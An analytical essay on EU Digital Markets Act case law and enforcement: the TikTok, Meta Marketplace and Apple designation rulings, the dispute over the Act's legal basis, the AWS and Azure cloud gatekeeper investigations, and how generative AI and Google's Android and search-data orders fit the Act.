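ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued in November 2023. It accepted that it had reached the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, and ByteDance was worth more than €75 billion, though its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion. ByteDance complained that the Commission had dismissed its rebuttal without an investigation.

The General Court's press release on the judgment, *Digital Markets Act* (2024), summarises ByteDance's rebuttal. ByteDance said that its market value came mainly from China and so revealed little about its impact in Europe. It argued that many TikTok users also used other social networks (multi-homing) and that it had no ecosystem of linked products to retain them. It also described itself as a challenger whose format Meta and Alphabet had copied with Reels and Shorts.

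The General Court dismissed ByteDance's case on 17 July 2024. It held that the firm bears the burden of proof and that its arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question. ByteDance had proposed a lower standard, under which doubts or prima facie evidence would be enough to trigger an investigation. The court did require the Commission to consider non-quantitative evidence if it relates directly to the presumptions. But the Act's preamble rules out arguments about market definition or efficiencies, both central to a defence under Article 102.

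The court found that ByteDance's market value and user numbers reflected its financial capacity and its potential to make money from Europeans. TikTok had reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram within a few years, and young people spent more time on it than on other networks. The court agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but said it had since consolidated its position despite competition from Reels and Shorts.

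This last finding is questionable because TikTok's rise is good evidence that a newcomer could break into social media, yet the court treated much the same growth as evidence that TikTok was entrenched. Both can be true if a market opens briefly and then closes. But the thresholds already largely measure growth in users, so a fast-growing challenger will find the third presumption very hard to rebut.

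The court also found that the Commission had made two errors. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission was wrong to call ByteDance's low EU turnover irrelevant, because a firm may use it, along with other evidence, to show that its presence in Europe is limited. The Commission also had not told ByteDance that it believed the company had an ecosystem. Neither error changed the result, because the court considered the remaining grounds sufficient.

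A firm also has very little time to make its case, because it must give the Commission its evidence during the designation procedure and cannot produce new rebuttal evidence in court. ByteDance received the Commission's preliminary views on 26 July 2023 and replied on 2 August. These limits can reasonably be defended, since the firm knows its own users best and a 45-day procedure cannot wait for late evidence. Still, ByteDance had to prepare most of its rebuttal before it knew what the Commission would say against it.

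ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, where 15 judges heard the case in May 2026. According to *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026), ByteDance's lawyer said that 70–80% of TikTok users also use several other platforms, so businesses can reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok.

On 15 October 2026, Advocate General Biondi advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeal. His opinion is not binding and covers only the parts of the appeal that the court asked him to address. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi kept the high standard of proof but added a limit on the Commission. Under the Act, the Commission "may" open an investigation when a firm's arguments are strong enough, and Biondi reads this as "must".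 The Commission had claimed some discretion on this point at the hearing. The court has not yet ruled.

Thibault Schrepel, a competition law scholar and critic of the Act, also looked at where the standard came from. In a database of 1,061 judgments, he found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance ruling. Biondi cites twelve judgments, none for a rule of competition law. This strongly supports Ibáñez Colomo's point that the Act's concepts would be independent. Under Article 102, a very large market share is evidence of dominance, but the authority must still build its decision around that evidence, and the firm can bring new material to court.

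### Meta, Apple and the boundaries of a service

Meta and Apple did not dispute that they were gatekeepers. They objected to the way the Commission had divided up or combined their products.

Meta told the Commission that Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, Marketplace and several smaller features made up one social network. This mattered because the duty to connect with smaller messaging services applies to Messenger only if it is a messaging service in its own right. On 3 June 2026, in a ruling summarised in the General Court's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the court sided with the Commission on Messenger. People can use Messenger separately from Facebook, through its own apps, and it has its own tools for businesses. The Commission could also count all of Messenger's users, including those who use Facebook. As in ByteDance's case, Meta had to produce substantiated arguments that manifestly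 called the presumptions into question, but did not.

The court annulled the designation of Marketplace, where people buy and sell goods. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta had limited how many listings each user could post. The change also removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. The Commission nevertheless relied only on data from the previous three years.

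The General Court found an error of law because the Commission had to judge Marketplace as it stood on the day of the decision. It also found the Commission's reasoning inadequate. The presumptions in Article 3(2) apply only to core platform services, so the Commission first had to explain why Marketplace still was one, and Marketplace could qualify only if it let businesses offer goods to consumers. The court called the factors the Commission had relied on hypothetical and incomplete, and said they did not allow Meta to understand the decision or the courts to review it. This is very close to the kind of limit Ibáñez Colomo had thought might follow from the right to effective judicial review.

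The law firm Harneys called this the first successful challenge to a designation (*EU Court partially annuls Meta's “gatekeeper” designations under the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Euronews (2026) described it as largely procedural, since the Commission had lifted the designation in April 2025. A Meta spokesperson said the ruling confirmed that Marketplace "should not have been designated in the first place" (Channels TV, *EU Court Hands Meta Partial Win Over Tech Rules*, 2026). That goes further than the court, which found only that the Commission had not justified the designation. A better-reasoned decision might have survived.

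Apple lost its case entirely on 8 July 2026. It argued that its app stores for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Apple TV were separate services and that only the iPhone store reached the thresholds. According to the General Court's press release *Digital services* (2026), the court held that all five stores have the same purpose, connecting developers with users. It found that the differences Apple pointed to came mainly from the devices and did not justify treating the stores separately.

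Apple also challenged the Commission's classification of iMessage as a core platform service, even though the Commission had decided in February 2024 not to designate Apple as a gatekeeper for it. The court declared this part of the challenge inadmissible because the classification alone imposes no duties.

The two rulings are consistent if the test is what a service does. Messaging and social networking are different activities, whereas every app store distributes apps. But the Commission extended the Act's coverage both times, once by splitting a product and once by combining several. Pinsent Masons' *Court gives guidance on EU Digital Markets Act ‘gatekeeper’ designations* concludes that the Commission has "appreciable flexibility" in drawing these boundaries but needs solid data to use it.

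So far, the courts have limited the Commission's discretion over procedure and reasoning much more than over substance. The Commission must consider qualitative evidence, look at current facts and give its reasons. When it has done so, the judges have largely accepted its view of what a gateway is. These designation judgments did not settle how far the Commission can go in defining gatekeepers' duties.

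### Whether firms were deterred from suing

The expectation that the Act would discourage litigation looks wrong if taken literally. Apple, Meta and ByteDance have brought challenges since the Act took effect in 2023, according to South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026). These companies are half of the first six gatekeepers. Apple, Meta and Google are also contesting later decisions under the Act. Opera, a rival browser maker, has also sued in the General Court over the decision not to designate Microsoft's browser.

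Ibáñez Colomo's forecast was comparative, though, and the comparison may prove more accurate. Gatekeepers have made many changes without any Commission decision, because the duties bind them directly. Without a decision, a firm has nothing to ask a court to annul. Under Article 102, by contrast, the Commission can impose a remedy only through a decision, which the firm can challenge.

The General Court refused to consider Apple's challenge to Article 6(7), the interoperability duty, because that article is neither the legal basis of Apple's designation as a gatekeeper nor directly connected with it. The court therefore did not decide whether the duty is lawful, although Apple has had to comply with it since March 2024.

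Suing doesn't delay the obligations much either. In February 2024 the General Court refused ByteDance's request for interim measures. Meta had to apply the Act to Marketplace from March 2024 until April 2025, and it won its case more than a year after that. The General Court (2026) still ruled on Meta's case because lifting a designation takes effect only from that day, whereas annulment removes it from the start and may support a claim for damages. A firm with Meta's resources may think that justifies two and a half years of litigation, but a smaller gatekeeper might not.

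### The challenge to the Act's legal basis

Ibáñez Colomo's remaining question was whether fairness and contestability can have a legal meaning apart from the Treaties' system of undistorted competition. In the TikTok ruling, the General Court took both definitions from the Act's preamble. It described contestability as rivals' ability to challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of their products, which fits easily within competition law. Fairness, as the court defined it, concerns an imbalance of rights and obligations that gives the gatekeeper a disproportionate advantage, and is much harder to reconcile with that body of law.

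The answer also affects the Act's validity. The Parliament and the Council adopted the Act under Article 114 TFEU, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Legislation to give effect to Article 102 normally rests on Article 103, under which the Council decides after merely consulting the Parliament.

In February 2026, Schrepel and Godefroy de Boiscuillé challenged this choice in *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality*. As Schrepel summarises the paper, they argue from the enforcement record of 2024 to 2026 that the Act controls the conduct of individual firms, as Article 102 does, although it is presented as a harmonisation measure. In their view, it reaches the same outcomes with less evidence. Google Search fits their argument, because the Commission ordered equal treatment of rival services under both the Act and Article 102.

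The case for Article 114 as the Act's legal basis starts from the lawmakers' reasons, which the General Court recounted in its 2024 ByteDance judgment. Member states had begun to adopt their own platform rules, and the differences threatened to fragment the market and raise compliance costs. The Act also covers gatekeepers that are not dominant, and lawmakers gave it an aim "complementary to, but different from" protecting undistorted competition. The court was describing the legislation and did not rule on its legal basis, which ByteDance had not challenged.

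Older cases support both sides. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising because it did not genuinely improve the internal market, as a measure under this power must. In 2010 the Court upheld EU price caps on mobile roaming under the same power. The roaming caps seem closer to the Digital Markets Act, since they also regulated the terms on which firms did business without requiring a finding that each firm was dominant.

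TikTok's designation is a problem for the claim that the Act is a version of Article 102. According to Wolters Kluwer, ByteDance put its market share at 8–12% at the appeal hearing, using evidence that the General Court had found inadmissible. If the figure is roughly right, Article 102 could hardly have applied to TikTok. In their paper, Schrepel and de Boiscuillé had set designation aside as the one part of the Act with no counterpart in Article 102. Schrepel now thinks designation supports their argument, because it borrows the idea of an ecosystem from an Article 102 judgment while dropping the accompanying rules of proof. But if lawmakers had created something new, one would also expect it to cover different firms and require different proof.

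The deadline for a direct action against the Act passed long ago. A gatekeeper can still argue that the Act is invalid when challenging a decision that applies it, and a national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice. Apple's pending cases against its specification decisions seem better suited than its designation case to contesting Article 6(7), since those decisions set out what that article requires of Apple.

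## Cloud services and generative AI under the Act

The designation rulings so far concern firms whose services had reached the numerical thresholds. No cloud service has reached them, so the Commission must use other evidence to show that a cloud provider is a gatekeeper. Generative AI raises a prior problem because it is not on the Act's list of core platform services. Searches turned up no statement by Ibáñez Colomo on either subject, so what follows applies the criteria he published in 2021, and the conclusions are not his.

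### Why cloud providers miss the thresholds

Cloud computing means renting processing power, storage or software over the internet. It has been on the Act's list of core platform services since the 2020 draft, but by October 2026 the Commission had not designated any provider as a gatekeeper for it.

The thresholds depend on the numbers of end users and business users, and an annex to the Act defines both terms for each kind of service. For cloud computing, an end user is someone who pays to use the provider's cloud services. A business user is a firm that offers its own cloud services on the provider's infrastructure.

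Suppose a supermarket chain with 10 million customers runs its online shop on Microsoft's cloud. The chain pays Microsoft, so it counts as one end user. Its customers buy nothing from Microsoft, so they probably don't count. The chain is not a business user, because it sells groceries. A cloud provider could therefore host much of the European economy and stay far below the threshold of 45 million end users.

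Manganelli (2026), in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, blames a structural mismatch. The Act assumes a platform with businesses on one side and their customers on the other, whereas cloud computing works more like a supply chain, in which the provider sells to a firm that uses the service to make its own product. He thinks this undermines the broader gateway test as well as the user counts. *The digital chessboard*, by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, treats the gap as a flaw in method that "a simple adjustment" would fix.

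The alliance is right about how users are counted, since a different annex could bring the largest providers above the thresholds at once. But meeting the thresholds only creates a presumption that a service is an important gateway. Even with a new counting method, it would still be unclear whom a cloud service stands between.

### Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure

On 18 November 2025 the Commission, together with the Dutch competition authority, began investigating the two largest cloud services in the EU, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025), it was examining whether they act as important gateways between businesses and consumers despite missing the Act's thresholds.

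On 25 June 2026 the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft its preliminary view that they are gatekeepers for cloud services. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) summarises the reasons. Both companies are already gatekeepers for other services, which the Commission takes as proof of their impact on the internal market. Their cloud businesses have a large turnover, and their capacity and investment seem to have outpaced those of competitors. They have many customers, who find it costly to leave. The two services have also led the market for many years, which the Commission treats as evidence of an entrenched position.

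The remaining reason is the Commission's finding that AI tools and partnerships have become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the extra demand from AI within their own ecosystems.

*Clouded Judgment*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre critical of the Act, replies that the Commission confuses gatekeeping with size. It accepts that a cloud service can be designated, but says the Commission must show that each condition is met. It also points out that cloud designations would be the first to rest entirely on qualitative criteria. The iPad's operating system, designated by the same route in 2024, was a much easier case because it had eleven times the required number of business users and was close to the end-user threshold. ICLE's *The DMA's Cloud Cuckoo Land* adds that cloud services do not sit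 between businesses and end users in the way an app store does.

Judging by the reasons published so far, this is a good objection. Most of those reasons show that AWS and Azure are large and hard to leave. A bank that cannot afford to leave AWS may pay too much for it, but customers can reach the bank whichever cloud it uses.

The Commission's point about AI could support a better argument, because both providers run catalogues in which business customers choose among AI models from several developers. A developer that wants to reach those customers has good reason to be in the catalogue, so here the cloud provider does connect two groups. The Commission does not make this argument explicitly in its summary, though it may in the full findings it sent to the companies. It can also answer that lawmakers deliberately put cloud computing on the list, and that this entry would have almost no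 use if only services like app stores could be gateways.

The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* welcomed the findings. The institute's Europe director, Max von Thun, accused both firms of using their dominance to "lock in customers, lock out competitors, and extract rents". His accusation describes an abuse of dominance, which Article 102 already prohibits, but it does not establish that either service is a gateway.

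AWS argued in June that the EU already regulates cloud services through its Data Act and that more rules could deter investment. The first point has some merit. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires providers to help customers switch and will ban switching charges from January 2027. It is too early to know whether the Act works, and that uncertainty supports waiting as much as it supports adding rules.

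CCIA, an industry association whose members include Amazon and Google, reported that Hinojo, a Spanish competition official, suggested at an event that ordinary competition law is already well equipped to deal with market failures in the cloud sector. But the remarks it quotes are milder. In them, he saw an obvious role for national competition authorities in "some of the issues" and wanted the Act and competition law to complement each other.

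The final decisions were due around November 2026. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report of 2 October that the Commission had drafted decisions designating both services, although they could be delayed. Searches in early December found no report that the Commission had adopted them.

### Whether the obligations suit cloud computing

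The Commission opened a third investigation on the same day in November 2025 to assess whether the Act's existing obligations deal effectively with unfair or anti-competitive practices in the cloud sector. *The DMA Meets the Cloud* (2026), from the Center for the Governance of Change at Spain's IE University, describes the question as whether those obligations are adequate for cloud markets at all.

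The wording of the Act gives grounds for doubt. Some duties would apply to a cloud gatekeeper, but lawmakers wrote several of the strongest for other services:

| Duty | Application to cloud services |
|---|---|
| Let users move their data elsewhere, free of charge (Article 6(9)) | Applies |
| No disproportionate conditions for ending a contract (Article 6(13)) | Applies |
| No obstacles to switching between applications used through the service (Article 6(6)) | Applies, but concerns the applications and not the cloud itself |
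| Free and effective interoperability (Article 6(7)) | Covers only operating systems and virtual assistants |
| Fair terms of access for business users (Article 6(12)) | Covers only app stores, search engines and social networks |

Stan writes that gatekeepers must work with rival services, which is true of Apple's iPhone software but would be much less true of AWS. The Act's current duties would give little help to a customer that wants to run half of a system on Azure and half on a smaller European cloud. The duties that do apply mostly help customers who are leaving a provider altogether, and they overlap with the Data Act.

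The Commission can fix some of this without new legislation. Under Article 12, it may extend an existing duty from one kind of core platform service to another through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission expects to report within 18 months of opening the inquiry, and the report should include proposals for updating the duties, according to International Business Times UK's *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power*.

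If the Commission designated AWS and Azure in November 2026 as planned, their six months to comply would end in May 2027, eighteen months after November 2025. Amazon and Microsoft would be redesigning contracts and products to meet a set of duties just as the Commission was finishing its assessment of whether they were the right ones.

### Three legal routes to generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images or other content on request. The Act entered into force in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the law firm Hausfeld notes in *Regulating artificial intelligence*. The Commission set out its position in a September 2024 policy brief. Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act* quotes the brief as identifying two main ways the Act matters for generative AI, and changing the Act would be a third.

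| Route | What it requires | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| AI built into a designated service | The AI feature is part of that service | AI summaries in Google Search |
| A chatbot as an existing kind of service | The chatbot fits a definition, and its provider meets the conditions for designation | ChatGPT as a search engine or virtual assistant |
| A new category | A legislative proposal, then adoption by the Parliament and the Council | AI agents as a core platform service |

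The first route needs no new decision on who is a gatekeeper. For example, Google cannot escape the ban on favouring its own services by having an AI model write part of the results page. Even Open Future's *Our submission to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (2025), which argues for extending the Act, accepts that the Act already provides a basis for action against AI built into a listed service. This route is limited by the question of when a feature becomes a separate service, which the parties also disputed over Google's results pages.

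The second route depends on definitions that predate ChatGPT. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. A chatbot that consults the live web arguably does this, while one that answers only from its training does not. The Act defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. This definition fits an AI agent that books a train better than it fits a chatbot that describes the timetable. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, treats chatbots, virtual assistants and agents as separate categories and finds that agents do not clearly fit any category in the Act.

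ChatGPT's duties under the Act would depend on how it is classified. As a search engine, it would have to share search data with rival search engines, which on the wording of Article 6(11) would include Google. As a virtual assistant, it would instead have to offer other firms interoperability.

OpenAI would also have to meet the conditions for designation. It reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. But the presumption of an entrenched position requires meeting the threshold in three financial years, and the feature appeared only in October 2024. Unless the Commission counted use of ChatGPT as a whole, that presumption could not apply before the end of 2027. Until then the Commission would have to build a qualitative case, as it is doing with AWS.

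The third route is the slowest. The original Act took 21 months from proposal to adoption, and a market investigation would normally come first. Alba Ribera Martínez, who set out three scenarios for generative AI under the Act in Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI in Check*, had explored this option by 2024. The Commission consulted on AI during its statutory review but concluded in April 2026 that the Act needs no revision. Generative AI therefore stayed off the list, so the Commission has to rely on the first two routes.

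### The case for and against a new category

Open Future supports extending the Act because the present framework works best when AI is part of an existing service. If a chatbot became the main way people found products and information, its owner could favour its own services much as Google did, and the Act would apply only if the chatbot met one of the existing definitions. Waiting also risks acting too late, since the Act is supposed to protect markets before they close to competition.

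In its comments on regulation, ICLE opposes a new category for AI under the Act. It argues that grouping different AI systems together would favour some technologies over others, and that new firms are entering at every level of the industry. It considers the market leaders hardly gatekeepers, because start-ups took the early lead in generative AI.

The evidence about start-ups is a strong reason not to designate any company yet, but a weaker reason to keep AI off the list, because listing a service imposes no duties on anyone. Cloud computing was on the list for years without any designations. But a category defined too early may describe the wrong thing, and lawmakers would then have to amend it or leave the Commission to interpret it broadly.

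A separate ICLE paper on AI agents argues that fixed rules become outdated faster than competition law, whose open standards can adapt as markets change. In December 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into Meta's terms for rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp. This fits the paper's view, because the Commission relied on competition law (Article 102 TFEU) even though WhatsApp is a designated service under the Act. Google's case counts against that view, because the Commission used obligations in the Act that were written before ChatGPT existed to open Android to AI assistants.

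### The orders on Android and search data

In January 2026 the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do for rivals, and it adopted a decision in each on 16 July. One decision specifies how the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) applies to Android, Google's phone operating system. Google must give other firms' AI assistants access to Android's features on equal terms with its own assistant, Gemini. According to *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* (Siddiqui, 2026), users will be able to wake their preferred assistant by voice, as they now do with "Hey Google", and let it carry out tasks inside other apps.

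Google says that giving outside software such deep permissions would bypass safety protections built into the hardware. The concern is reasonable, since an assistant that can operate a banking app can also do damage there. But Google's objection gives no reason to think that Gemini would be safe with the same permissions and every competitor unsafe. The decision partly addresses the concern by letting Google certify the assistants that use five of the features, which is a way to distinguish safe assistants from unsafe ones.

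The other decision concerns the search data that rivals had previously declined to license. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* that AI chatbots may receive the data as well as conventional search engines. Recipients get daily records with the approximate region of each search, for five years, at prices based on cost. Google tried to remove more than 90% of unique queries but failed. Rare queries are probably the most useful to a small rival, which sees too few of them to learn from its own users, but they are also the most likely to identify a person.

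Gizchina's *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant* (2026) gives the deadlines as the end of 2026 for search data and June 2027 for Android.

According to eucrim, it was an open question when the proceedings began whether chatbots could receive the data. Article 6(11) gives data only to firms that run search engines, so a chatbot that qualifies must count as a search engine for that purpose. OpenAI could hardly claim Google's data as a search engine and then deny being one if the Commission proposed to designate it.

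### Burden, limits and fit

Ibáñez Colomo's main test was who bears the burden of intervention. The Commission bears more of that burden in the cloud cases than it did with TikTok, because it has no presumption to rely on, but only at the designation stage. Once it has designated AWS and Azure, all the applicable duties follow automatically, and the companies must work out how to comply. A telecoms regulator, by contrast, has to identify the problem before imposing duties. The Commission is examining that kind of question in its third cloud investigation, but it can designate the companies before it has an answer.

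In the Android order, by contrast, the Commission designed the remedy itself and did not have to prove that rival assistants needed it. Under Article 6(7), Google must still justify any security measures it takes as strictly necessary and proportionate.

Ibáñez Colomo also asked what would limit the Commission's choice of firms. None of the factors for qualitative designation, such as switching costs, has a minimum. The Commission chose the largest and second-largest cloud providers. That is a sensible place to stop, but its published reasons do not explain why the third-largest should be exempt. Many suppliers of business software also have large customer bases that find it expensive to leave. The gateway condition separates these suppliers from gatekeepers, so if the final decisions explain it poorly, little would limit the Commission's choice. The General Court annulled the Marketplace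 designation for inadequate reasoning on a similar point, which gives Amazon and Microsoft an obvious ground of appeal.

The Act's duties fit cloud computing and AI differently. Several very large providers compete in cloud computing, so it does not look like a natural monopoly. Ibáñez Colomo's doubts about creating competition inside a bottleneck should therefore apply less strongly to it than to search. But the Act's duties are poorly designed for cloud computing, so the Commission may have to change them before it can achieve more there.

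The Android order suits its market better than the data order does. It is meant to stop Google from using its control of phones to win the market for assistants, and Ibáñez Colomo accepted that regulation can prevent that kind of leveraging. The data order pursues a goal he thought nearly impossible, serious competition in general search. Chatbots may have a better chance than earlier rivals because they offer a different product, but then the competition would come from technological change, as he expected, rather than from the order. Comparing chatbots that take Google's data with similar ones that do not could separate the two causes. If only the first group improves its answers and gains users, the duty to share data will have made a difference.
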